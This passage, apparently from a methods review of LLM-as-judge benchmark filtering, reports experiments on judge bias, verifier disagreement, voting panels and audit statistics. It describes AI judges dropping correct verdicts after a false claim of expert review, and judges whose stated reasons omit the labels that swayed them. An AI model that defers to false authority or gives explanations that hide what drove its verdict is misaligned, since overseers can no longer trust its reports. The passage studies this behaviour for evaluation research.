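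Each of four judges assessed about 980 items three times, and the majority verdict counted. Each judge then assessed every item three more times with one sentence added to the prompt, a claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This claim was false whenever the judge's original verdict was right.

Across all four judges combined, the remark overturned 730 of 2,876 correct verdicts, or about 25%. The rate ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 3% to 77% for individual combinations of judge and dataset. A much weaker remark, whose supposed author admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about 8%.

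In one example, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the remark, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and answered yes with a confidence of 0.99. With the remark, it found the same records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and answered no with a confidence of 0.70.

Brown and colleagues had three models classify the causes of such reversals. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the reversals followed the pattern in this example, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Telling such a judge to investigate more thoroughly is unlikely to help, because it already has the evidence.

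The evidence still had some influence. The judge changed its verdict 46% of the time when its first verdict was wrong (and the remark therefore right), compared with 25% when its first verdict was right.

For a benchmark filter, remarks that falsely report success are more harmful than those that falsely report failure, because they lead to false acceptances. They were less effective on four of the five datasets, but they still overturned between 12% and 28% of correct "failed" verdicts, depending on the judge.

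In a separate comparison, an added warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5% and its helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

### An earlier model's verdict

In a benchmark pipeline, an earlier verdict is more likely to come from another model than from a human expert. Brown and colleagues tested whether the claimed source affects the judge by asking Sonnet 4.6 to mark the kinds of error in an agent's work. When the prompt attributed a list of errors to a domain expert, the judge marked 80% of the error types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 38% when the prompt attributed the list to an earlier model judge.

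*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an earlier verdict affects a model's judgment of single items with human labels. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 items from a company's messaging campaigns into three classes. An earlier model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 items, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a label they knew to be wrong, and it changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts to match.

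A warning to disregard the earlier label reduced those changes to 7 of 163. But on a separate task with numerical scores, the same kind of warning did not reduce the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt where possible.

The effect of a hint matters when a builder uses two judges in turn and the second sees the first's verdict. Suppose the second judge would reject 80% of the unsound items that reach it, but seeing the first judge's approval reverses a tenth of those rejections. It then accepts 28% of the unsound items instead of 20%.

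### What the written reasons leave out

Builders often ask a judge to explain its verdict, partly to spot bad reasoning. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations mention hints that affect the verdict. Six judges chose the better of two responses and gave a brief reason. The researchers added invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one response and 2025 for the other, and then swapped them.

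The shift in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first response when the labels were swapped. Positive values show that the judge favoured the 2025 date, the human author or the educated author. Each dataset had only 100 pairs, so small shifts mean little.

| Judge | Material | Label | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
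| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human or model author | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Most large shifts came with few or no mentions of the label. In the last row, the judge often mentioned the label, but its choices hardly changed. A builder therefore can't tell from the judge's reasons whether a label affected the verdicts, or by how much.

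These are older models, and the researchers asked for only a short reason. Newer judges that write out longer reasoning may mention hints more often, as the judge in the database example did. But a judge can be influenced by a hint without mentioning it, so *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of judges that label responses safe or unsafe, treats its count of explicit mentions as a lower bound. To measure a hint's effect, a builder has to run the same items with and without the hint and compare the verdicts.

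In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), one model wrote both summaries in each pair, but verdicts still moved towards the summary with the favoured label when one was labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older system's. Differences in quality between the two responses therefore don't explain such shifts. One prompt that asked for reasoning made the shift larger for all five judges.

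### Biases that depend on comparing two responses

Much of the evidence on judge bias comes from comparisons like these, and some of it doesn't apply when the judge sees one item at a time. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogued twelve biases and tested ten of them only by having judges compare two responses. Those ten include the two best known, preferences for responses in a certain position and for longer responses.

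Answer order can't affect a support check with a single gold answer, but the order of the possible verdicts can. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six judges score single texts on a five-point scale while varying the order in which the prompt listed the scores. An unbiased judge would choose the score listed last 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B chose it 31% of the time on one set of summaries, while GPT-OSS 20B favoured the score listed first and GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no preference.

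The bias remained with only two options, so it may also affect a choice between SUPPORTED and NOT SUPPORTED. A builder can check by running a sample of items with the options in both orders.

Length bias is smaller, but still present, when the judge scores one response at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the losing response in each pair wordier without intending to improve it. The judge's preference then flipped in 35.2% of cases when it compared the two directly, and in 9.25% when it scored them separately. The second figure counts changes in which response scored higher, not changes in pass-or-fail verdicts. All four judges were open models from 2024. Gold answers are usually short, which probably leaves less room for this bias in a support check.

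Ye and colleagues tested the remaining two biases by having judges score single answers. One is a judge's preference for its own output, and the other is a change in score when the judge is told that an answer refines an earlier one. A builder who sends rewritten items back to the judge should therefore present them as new.

Deference to authority also occurs when the judge assesses a single item rather than comparing two, as the expert remarks showed. The effects of date and author labels on single-item judgments are less certain, because Marioriyad and colleagues tested those labels only on pairs.

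### Hints in a support-check prompt

None of these experiments varied the labels in a support-check prompt, so we can only infer how their results apply to that task. The term "gold answer" may itself be a hint, because it implies that someone has already approved the answer. In the lighthouse item, a judge asked about "the gold answer, 1871" might be more likely to pass it than one asked about "the proposed answer, 1871". A respected publisher's name above the reference text might also make the judge more lenient.

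Showing a judge an accepted answer can help. Kumar and colleagues found that when each question had a single acceptable answer, adding it to the source material raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) by about five points. But their judge used the accepted answer to check a different one, whereas a support check tests the gold answer itself.

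Worked examples in the prompt can also act as hints. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this directly for grading in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, where Llama 3.1 8B compared answers to questions about videos with the gold answers. When three of the four examples in the prompt were accepted answers, the judge passed 86% of answers, while people passed 56.5%. Out of 200 answers, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected only 7.

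With three rejected examples and one accepted, the model passed 58%, close to the human figure. The result comes from one small model, and the set with mostly accepted examples also had a different mix of question types. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples is still an easy precaution.

A benchmark builder can test how the prompt's label for the answer affects the judge by using items whose supporting sentence has been deleted. If the judge passes 12 of 100 such items when the label is "gold" and 5 when it is "proposed", the "gold" label is probably causing false acceptances. The builder also needs to compare the labels on items whose text does support the answer, because the neutral label may increase false rejections.

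Some extra information has to stay in the prompt, such as the year that a page on the minimum wage describes. The builder can leave out the publisher's name and any earlier verdict.

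## Two verifiers, different verdicts: the Reddit Answers audit

Two verifiers can disagree about the same claim and evidence even when neither receives a hint. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audits Reddit Answers, a search feature that finds Reddit comments and writes an answer from them. The audit is mostly about whose comments reach the answers, but an appendix reports a test in which two models checked whether comments supported 2,000 claims from the answers. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini, a general OpenAI model from 2024, marked 11.0%.

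As in the TREC study, the task is close to a support check, but the statements come from generated answers, and many of them are advice rather than short facts.

### How each verifier reached its verdict

Goyal and colleagues first split the answers into the smallest statements that a verifier could check separately. For example, a sentence might tell a user to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and others have disputed it successfully. That sentence makes three claims: the user should call, the charge may be reversible, and other people have disputed it successfully.

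The audit then checked each claim against three sets of evidence: the comments quoted in the answer, the comments listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar comments that the system had retrieved but not shown. A claim counted as unsupported only if it failed against all three sets, so a claim with no real support had three chances to pass by mistake. The same problem arises when a model rewrites an item until the judge accepts it, or when a builder tries several pages for one gold answer and keeps the item if any page passes.

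MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, without giving reasons. A score above 0.5 counts as supported. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained the original MiniCheck models partly on artificial examples. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when combined, and then a document containing them. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The training data therefore included the same claim with and without its evidence, much like the paired examples that taught Llama-3.1-8B to abstain in the deletion experiments.

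The best original model had 770 million parameters and scored 74.7% on a collection of ten datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much. These scores average the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. Goyal and colleagues used a later version with 7 billion parameters, for which they cite a score of 77.4%. GPT-4o-mini had no special training for the task and worked from a prompt asking whether the evidence supported the claim.

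Both verifiers flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Those percentages give the following counts.

| | GPT-4o-mini: supported | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: supported | 1,378 | 46 |
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 402 | 174 |

MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini agree on 77.6% of claims, with a kappa of 0.33. Much of the disagreement comes from MiniCheck being stricter. Even if its flags had included every claim that GPT-4o-mini flagged, kappa would have been at most 0.47.

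The verifiers also agreed more on comments quoted in the answer (kappa 0.42) than on comments retrieved but not shown (0.09). A quoted comment is often the direct source of a claim, while a comment chosen for its similarity may discuss the same subject without confirming or contradicting the claim. The 0.09 may exaggerate the difference, because kappa also falls when nearly all verdicts are the same. Goyal and colleagues don't give the pass rates for each set, which would show whether this happened.

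### Why the true rate stays unknown

There are reasons to distrust both verifiers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets and found that they were inconsistent with each other and biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of its source. Reddit Answers paraphrases heavily and combines comments, so if MiniCheck has the same biases, some of its 576 rejections are false. Tang and colleagues also assumed that a single document is enough to support each claim, which is doubtful for a claim about what several users report.

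GPT-4o-mini may err in the other direction. In the deletion experiments, it often kept its verdict on familiar claims after the evidence was removed. It could similarly accept advice such as "call your provider" because it sounds right, even if no comment gives it.

The counts can't show which verifier is closer to the truth. The four counts have a fixed total, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the true share of unsupported claims and two error rates for each verifier. Each row below reproduces all four counts exactly, assuming the verifiers' errors are independent.

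| True share unsupported | Unsupported claims MiniCheck catches | Supported claims MiniCheck flags | Unsupported claims GPT-4o-mini catches | Supported claims GPT-4o-mini flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 100% | 23% | 100% | 3% |
| 11.0% | 79% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| 28.8% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| 36.4% | 79% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The true share could be between 8.0% and 36.4%, and the range is wider if the errors are not independent. Goyal and colleagues say the rate can't be identified and treat the 8.7% overlap as a conservative signal. That is sensible, but the true share could be lower than 8.7%, since both verifiers can wrongly flag the same claim.

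MiniCheck's published score of 77.4% doesn't establish the true share either. Of the four rows, only the one with a true share of 11.0% gives MiniCheck a score close to this, and it requires GPT-4o-mini to make no mistakes. More likely, the verifiers share some errors, or MiniCheck's accuracy is different on Reddit comments.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is fully reliable. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes adding a third test, which gives seven independent counts for seven unknowns. Another solution is to apply two tests to two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six counts for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses this method and notes that it assumes each test is equally accurate in both populations and the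 tests' errors are independent.

The subjects of the Reddit questions could serve as the populations. Both verifiers flagged the largest share of claims in finance, 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. But language models often make the same errors, so the estimates could be badly wrong. A builder would do better to have people label a sample that includes claims both verifiers passed.

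### Either verifier or both?

A benchmark builder with two verifiers can keep an item if either verifier passes it, or only if both do. The table treats each of the 2,000 claims as a benchmark item and shows how many unsupported claims each rule would keep if one of the verifiers were always right.

| Keep a claim if | Removed | Kept | Unsupported and kept, if GPT-4o-mini is right | Unsupported and kept, if MiniCheck is right |
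|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passes it | 174 | 1,826 | 46 (2.5%) | 402 (22.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini passes it | 220 | 1,780 | 0 | 402 (22.6%) |
| MiniCheck passes it | 576 | 1,424 | 46 (3.2%) | 0 |
| Both pass it | 622 | 1,378 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the claims that both verifiers pass discards 402 supported claims if GPT-4o-mini is right, and the kept set may still include unsupported ones. If the true share is 36.4%, as in the last row of the earlier table, 106 of the 1,378 kept claims (7.7%) are unsupported.

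The stricter rule suits a builder who can generate more items cheaply. It may also make the benchmark easier, because a verifier biased against paraphrase would remove the items whose answers are hardest to match to the text. For expensive, hand-written items, it makes more sense to have people read the 448 on which the verifiers disagree. (Some builders have agents challenge each other's findings first, as the section on BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS describes.)

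### When a vote helps

A builder with three judges can also take a majority vote. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of the sound items and 20% of the unsound ones in the earlier pool of 800 sound and 200 unsound items. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority passes an unsound item with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. If all three judges make the same errors, the vote always gives the same verdict as a single judge.

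| Rule | Sound items kept | Unsound items kept | Error rate among kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 794 | 21 | 2.6% |
| All three must pass, independent errors | 686 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Either rule, fully shared errors | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |

Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where they fall on entailment, a task close to a support check. Nine models from seven families read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

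Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges the formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. On the main dataset ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

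All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes.

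Voting also did little for accuracy. The panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, and its best member scored 71.8%. On another entailment dataset, the panel scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. Finding the best judge requires human labels, but a builder who has them may gain more by using that judge alone than by taking a vote.

Choosing judges only for their independence can make a panel less accurate. Hossain and colleagues had models compare pairs of responses. Ten verdicts from five small open models, each prompted in two ways, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, while verdicts from three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. But on the same 400 pairs, the leading models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the small models (counting ties as wrong). A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and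 scored 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel's majority was the most accurate.

### A permissive panel

The three small judges in *IndicIPR-QA*, the benchmark on Indian intellectual property law, rarely gave identical scores, and their panel is an example of another way voting can fail. They scored answers from 1 to 3 on four criteria, one of which was whether the answer was the shortest correct extract from the law. The same arithmetic applies to this criterion, although it doesn't test support.

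Gemma 3 12B, judging alone, gave the lowest score for length to 4.2% of answers. A panel of Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which used any score that at least two of the models agreed on, gave the lowest score to 0.4%. Across all four criteria, Gemma flagged 222 of the 4,462 pairs and the panel flagged 26.

The panel's lower count doesn't mean that the answers were good. If each of the three judges independently flagged 4.2% of answers, at least two would flag the same answer in about 0.5% of cases. Two law graduates checked 200 pairs, and both gave the lowest score for length to 36 (18%). They saw long passages cut short, so their figure is uncertain too, but it is much closer to Gemma's than to the panel's.

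Even when judges make independent errors, a majority vote improves on one judge only if each judge catches more than half of the faults. If three independent judges each catch 20%, a majority vote catches about 10%. For rare faults that most judges miss, a builder should review every item that any judge flags.

### Does splitting an answer into claims help?

Goyal and colleagues split answers into claims before checking them, and a builder could do the same with long gold answers. Zhang tested whether splitting answers makes a judge more accurate in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). Although the labels were "supported", "partially supported" and "unsupported", the judges were grading candidate answers against reference answers.

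Earlier comparisons often changed several things at once. Zhang used the same models and inputs for each method, with instructions of similar detail and a single call per verdict. In an "atomic" prompt, Zhang told the judge to list the candidate's claims and check each one against the reference. In a "holistic" prompt, Zhang asked for an overall verdict on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. In a third prompt, Zhang told the judge to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered them.

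The table gives accuracy on 400 answers each from ASQA and TruthfulQA. In both datasets, half the answers copied the reference. ASQA questions have several readings, and the other half of its answers covered only some of a question's readings. The other half in TruthfulQA stated a misconception.

| Dataset | Judge | Splits the candidate | No splitting | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
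| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% |

Splitting the candidate into claims did badly on ASQA because a list of what an answer says can't show what it left out. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial, compared with 46.5% without splitting and 87% when it split the reference. Unlike the holistic prompt, the atomic one didn't mention completeness, but adding it left Opus's accuracy at 78% on a sample of 50 answers, while three holistic prompts scored between 88% and 94%.

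These results depend on counting an incomplete answer as only partly supported. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. Under those labels, splitting the candidate beat the holistic prompt by only one or two answers for all three judges, and splitting the reference came last.

The looser standard is right for most support checks. A reference text contains far more than the gold answer should, so a judge that required the answer to cover the whole text would reject nearly everything. TruthfulQA is therefore the better guide, and splitting the candidate gained between 0.5 and about 3 percentage points there. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting claims before checking them against documents. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Many gold answers also contain only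 one claim, so they can't be split.

Questions that ask for a list are an exception. One of Zhang's examples asks for something that the Iranian carmaker Saipa manufactured. The reference lists five cars and the candidate only two, and Opus passed the candidate when it checked each claim separately. If a benchmark question asked for all the cars and its gold answer had only those two, a test-taker who named all five could lose credit. For such questions, the builder can have the judge list every answer that the text gives and then compare that list with the gold answer.

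## What passes a filter: the human audit of the RARE benchmark

Nobody labelled the 2,000 Reddit claims by hand, so the counts could not show which verifier was right. For *RARE*, an April 2026 paper by Hanjun Cho and Jay-Yoon Lee, people labelled a sample of both the items a filter had kept and the items it had rejected. RARE is a method for building benchmarks that test search programs on collections where many documents repeat the same facts. Cho and Lee used it to make RedQA, a set of 2,418 questions about company filings, patents, US federal law and Wikipedia articles.

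### Two filters and what each one tests

GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, first splits the documents into single facts, such as "NVIDIA purchases memory from SK Hynix Inc." The same model then acts as the information filter and drops facts that are incomplete, trivial or only about the document itself. "The merger was announced" fails because it omits which companies merged. The filter assesses each fact without comparing it with the document, so it doesn't check whether the document supports the fact. If the extraction step had changed a date from 2022 to 2023, the fact would still be complete and could pass.

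GPT-5 then combines one to four facts into a question and writes ten versions of it. The question filter puts each version through five tests, using a separate prompt for each test, and rejects any version that fails one. Three tests check that the question is clear, doesn't refer to things like "the table above", and doesn't give away part of the answer. The information equivalence test checks whether the question needs all the chosen facts and nothing else. The answerability test checks whether the text is enough for a clear and unique answer.

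Only answerability and information equivalence come close to a support check, but both more closely resemble Google's sufficient-context test. The pipeline generates the answer during the answerability step, so the judge has no earlier gold answer to test.

The answerability test rejected few questions. In the three specialised domains (finance, patents and law), 92% to 98% of questions passed it, depending on the domain and the number of facts. Only 52% to 81% passed the test that checks whether a question gives away its answer. The audit combines all five tests, so a builder can't use it to work out how often the judge accepts an unsupported answer.

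### The audit of 480 items

Cho and Lee sampled 240 items from each filter, half that it had passed and half that it had failed. They spread the sample evenly over the three specialised domains and over questions built from one, two, three and four facts. Eight researchers in language processing judged 60 items each, using the same criteria as the filter. That comes to one researcher per item, apart from about 17 items that the group discussed, so the audit does not measure how well the researchers agreed.

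| | Filter passes the item | Filter fails the item |
|---|---|---|
| Information filter: sound, according to people | 112 | 51 (false rejections) |
| Information filter: unsound, according to people | 8 (false acceptances) | 69 |
| Question filter: sound, according to people | 108 | 59 (false rejections) |
| Question filter: unsound, according to people | 12 (false acceptances) | 61 |

The paper reports the 20 false acceptances as 4.2% of all 480 items. But the filters had rejected 240 of those items, and only an accepted item can be a false acceptance. Among the 240 items that the filters kept, the rate is 8.3%. If the audit had included three times as many rejected items, the 4.2% figure would have fallen to 2.1% without any change in the filters.

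The information filter let through 8 faults in 120 kept items (6.7%), and the question filter let through 12 in 120 (10%). The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 3% to 13% for the information filter and 6% to 17% for the question filter.

The 10% is the better guide to RedQA because RedQA's items are questions, but it isn't RedQA's error rate. For each question, the pipeline ranks the versions that passed and releases only the best one, which may be less likely to have a fault than the average version. The audit also left out the Wikipedia questions, which make up 28% of the benchmark.

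Faults in the facts can carry over into the questions. If each fact had an independent 6.7% chance of being faulty, about 24% of four-fact questions would contain at least one faulty fact. The true share is probably lower, because the pipeline uses only the three top-ranked facts from each passage and the question filter may catch some of the remaining faults. Still, one of the paper's sample questions asks for the "attestation provider" and the internal control framework used in an audit without naming the company, so a strict reader would fail it on clarity.

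People judged 110 of the 240 rejected items (46%) to be sound. Cho and Lee accept this loss because they think a flawed question does more harm than a missing one. The loss is also cheap, since the whole benchmark cost about $660 in model fees, or 27 cents per question. But the filter also changes the mix of subjects, because between 35% and 45% of the attempts to write a patent question produced one that passed, compared with 47% to 71% for Wikipedia.

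### Reweighting an evenly split sample

The paper reports a recall of 89.6% for the information filter, which rejected 69 of the 77 faulty facts in the sample. That figure applies to the full set of facts only if the filter keeps exactly half of them, as it did in the audit sample.

In the three audited domains, the filter kept about 60,800 of 106,900 facts, or 57%. Each of the 120 kept facts in the audit therefore represents about 507 facts, and each of the 120 rejected ones about 384. With these weights, the 8 missed faults represent about 4,050 and the 69 caught faults about 26,500, which gives a recall of 86.7%.

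The correction is small here because 57% is close to half. The last row of this table shows the result for the same audit counts if the filter had kept 90% of the facts.

| Share of facts the filter keeps | Faulty facts it rejects (recall) | Faulty facts it accepts | Sound facts it accepts | Error rate among kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the audit | 89.6% | 10.4% | 68.7% | 6.7% |
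| 57%, as in the full set | 86.7% | 13.3% | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 90%, hypothetical | 48.9% | 51.1% | 95.2% | 6.7% |

A builder who used the uncorrected 89.6% in the last case would think the filter caught about nine in ten faults, when it caught fewer than half. The error rate among kept items doesn't need this correction, because it uses only the kept half of the sample.

A precise correction isn't possible for the question filter, because the paper doesn't report what share of all the question versions passed. It does report that at least one of the ten versions passed 48% of the time in the audited domains. The share of versions that passed must therefore be between 4.8% (if one passed in each successful group) and 48% (if all ten did). Over that range, recall falls from 99% to 85%, compared with the published 83.6%.

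### What other audits sampled

Four other audits from 2026 have headline figures that look comparable, but each drew its sample from a different set of items.

*No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of Indonesian cultural questions in which a test-taker must first work out which province a clue refers to. Three models judged the questions without a reference text. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from parametric knowledge. They then used a process close to a support check, in which a small judge compared individual claims with Wikipedia or other selected websites.

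In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used a model that searched official sources to look for wrong gold answers in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For *MisleadQA*, people checked directly whether the texts supported the recorded answers.

| Audit | What it sampled | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RARE* | 240 kept and 240 rejected items | 20 faults among kept items, 110 sound items among rejected ones | Errors in each half |
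| Permadi and colleagues | 3,000 random questions, before filtering | Precision 0.78, recall 0.82 | The judges' errors on the whole pool |
| Saeed and Razniewski | 129 verdicts, equal numbers of each kind | 87.9% to 93.9% agreement on two of three verdicts | Reliability of each verdict |
| Berriche and colleagues | 50 verdicts on questions that models disputed | 46 confirmed | Reliability on disputed questions |
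| *MisleadQA* | 150 released items | 149 passed by both annotators | The finished dataset |

The recall of 0.82 for the Indonesian questions is not comparable with RARE's 89.6% because Permadi and colleagues count an acceptable question as the positive class. Their recall is therefore the share of acceptable questions that the judges accepted. The precision of 0.78 means that 22% of accepted questions were unacceptable. In an earlier reading of the same sample, 65% of the questions were acceptable. If that share is right, the judges rejected only about 57% of the unacceptable questions, which is their recall in RARE's sense.

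The judges also agreed with the annotators more closely on acceptable questions than on unacceptable ones (correlations of 0.72 to 0.75 versus 0.63 to 0.66). This was partly because people found the task hard too. Kappa between the two annotators averaged 0.54 and fell to 0.35 for questions whose clue combined two conditions. One of the three judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also written the questions.

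After seeing these results, Permadi and colleagues tightened the rule and rejected any question that even one judge marked as having a significant fault. The published figures may therefore overstate the errors that remained. But when a question had survived in only one language, a model later translated it into the other, which would copy any remaining fault.

The range of 87.9% to 93.9% for LLMpedia covers the verdicts "supported" and "insufficient" but not "refuted". In the larger sample, of 99 claims checked against Wikipedia, the judge called 33 claims refuted and the annotator called 24. The annotator therefore disagreed with at least 9 of the judge's 33 refutations, so agreement on that verdict was at most 73%.

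The "supported" verdict matters most for a benchmark filter. The published range implies that 2 or 4 of the 33 claims marked as supported by Wikipedia were not, and with so few claims the true error rate could be from about 2% to 27%. A single annotator saw each verdict and agreed or disagreed with it. Seeing the verdict may have raised the agreement, as it may have in the TREC study.

Berriche and colleagues checked a question only if at least half of the tested models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the gold answer. Of 48,662 questions, 1,140 met this condition. The verifier examined 998 of them and found the gold answer correct in 653 cases and wrong in 254, with 91 left uncertain. People then reviewed 50 of the verdicts and confirmed 46, or 92% (95% interval 81.2% to 96.8%). The verifier was wrong in two of the other four cases, and the reviewers could not settle the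 remaining two from the evidence.

As Berriche and colleagues say, neither figure is an error rate for the benchmarks. The 254 wrong answers are 0.5% of all questions. That share is closer to a minimum, because the search misses a wrong gold answer whenever the models share the mistake or disagree among themselves.

The result for *MisleadQA* is the best of the five, but the dataset had already been through two model screens and a human review, so the result is weak evidence of the models' accuracy as judges. The human reviewer did not confirm a problem in 155 of the 266 items (58%) that the models had flagged. The annotators also assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts matched them. In the one item that failed, the question was about a Jamie Elliott, but the text described a James Harry Elliott.

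That one fault in 150 items is a rate of 0.67%, but this sample also needs reweighting. The faulty item came from a group that supplied 50 of the 150 audited items but only 192 of the 959 items in the main dataset. Weighting each group by its size in the main dataset lowers the estimate to 0.4%.

### When a small sample contains no faults

Suppose a builder reads 50 kept items and finds nothing wrong, as happened with the forecasting questions in the first section. The upper limit on the error rate comes from a short calculation. If a share e of the items is faulty, the chance that 50 random items are all sound is (1 − e)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when e is 5.8%, so any error rate up to 5.8% is consistent with the sample at 95% confidence. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, that would be 58 faulty ones. (A two-sided 95% interval is a little wider and ends at 7.1%.)

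A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items read.

| Items read, all sound | Highest error rate consistent with the sample |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These limits hold only for random samples. Berriche and colleagues also audited the model that graded answers in their study. People agreed with all 80 gradings in a random sample, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7%. They then checked 120 gradings from two groups where mistakes seemed likely, such as answers on which the model and a simple text-matching program disagreed, and found seven errors.

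The second sample is better for learning how the judge fails, but its error rate of 5.8% applies only to those two groups, which made up about 11% of all gradings. Even if all seven errors came from the larger group, errors in that group would be only about 1.2% of all gradings.

### Correcting a pass rate

The first section estimated the share of sound items in a pool as g = (p − f) / (s − f), where p is the share of all items that the judge passes, and s and f are the shares of sound and unsound items that it passes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

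The RARE figures show why s and f have to be reweighted first. The audit did not cover the Wikipedia facts, but the information filter passed 73.2% of them. With the rates from the evenly split sample (s = 0.687 and f = 0.104), the formula puts the share of sound Wikipedia facts at 108%, which is impossible. With the reweighted rates (0.743 and 0.133), it gives 98%. That estimate is still rough, because its 95% interval runs from about 92% to past 100%, and it assumes that the filter makes the same errors on Wikipedia as on patents and company filings.

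The uncertainty has three sources. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p)/M + g²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − g)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

where M is the number of items that the judge assessed, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sound and unsound items that people labelled to measure s and f. Letting the judge assess more items shrinks only the first term. Dividing by (s − f)² makes all three terms larger, and greatly so if the judge accepts unsound items nearly as often as sound ones.

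Suppose the judge passes 1,400 of 2,000 items. On similar data, it accepts 90 of 100 items that people labeled sound and 30 of 100 that they labeled unsound. Then g = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.67, so about two-thirds of the pool is sound. By the formula for the error rate among kept items, about 14% of the 1,400 kept items, or 200, are unsound.

The 95% interval for the two-thirds estimate runs from 58% to 76%. If people had instead read 200 random items from the pool, the same amount of human work, the interval would have been narrower, from about 60% to 73%. Using the judge therefore made the estimate less precise in this example.

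### When a verifier saves human checks

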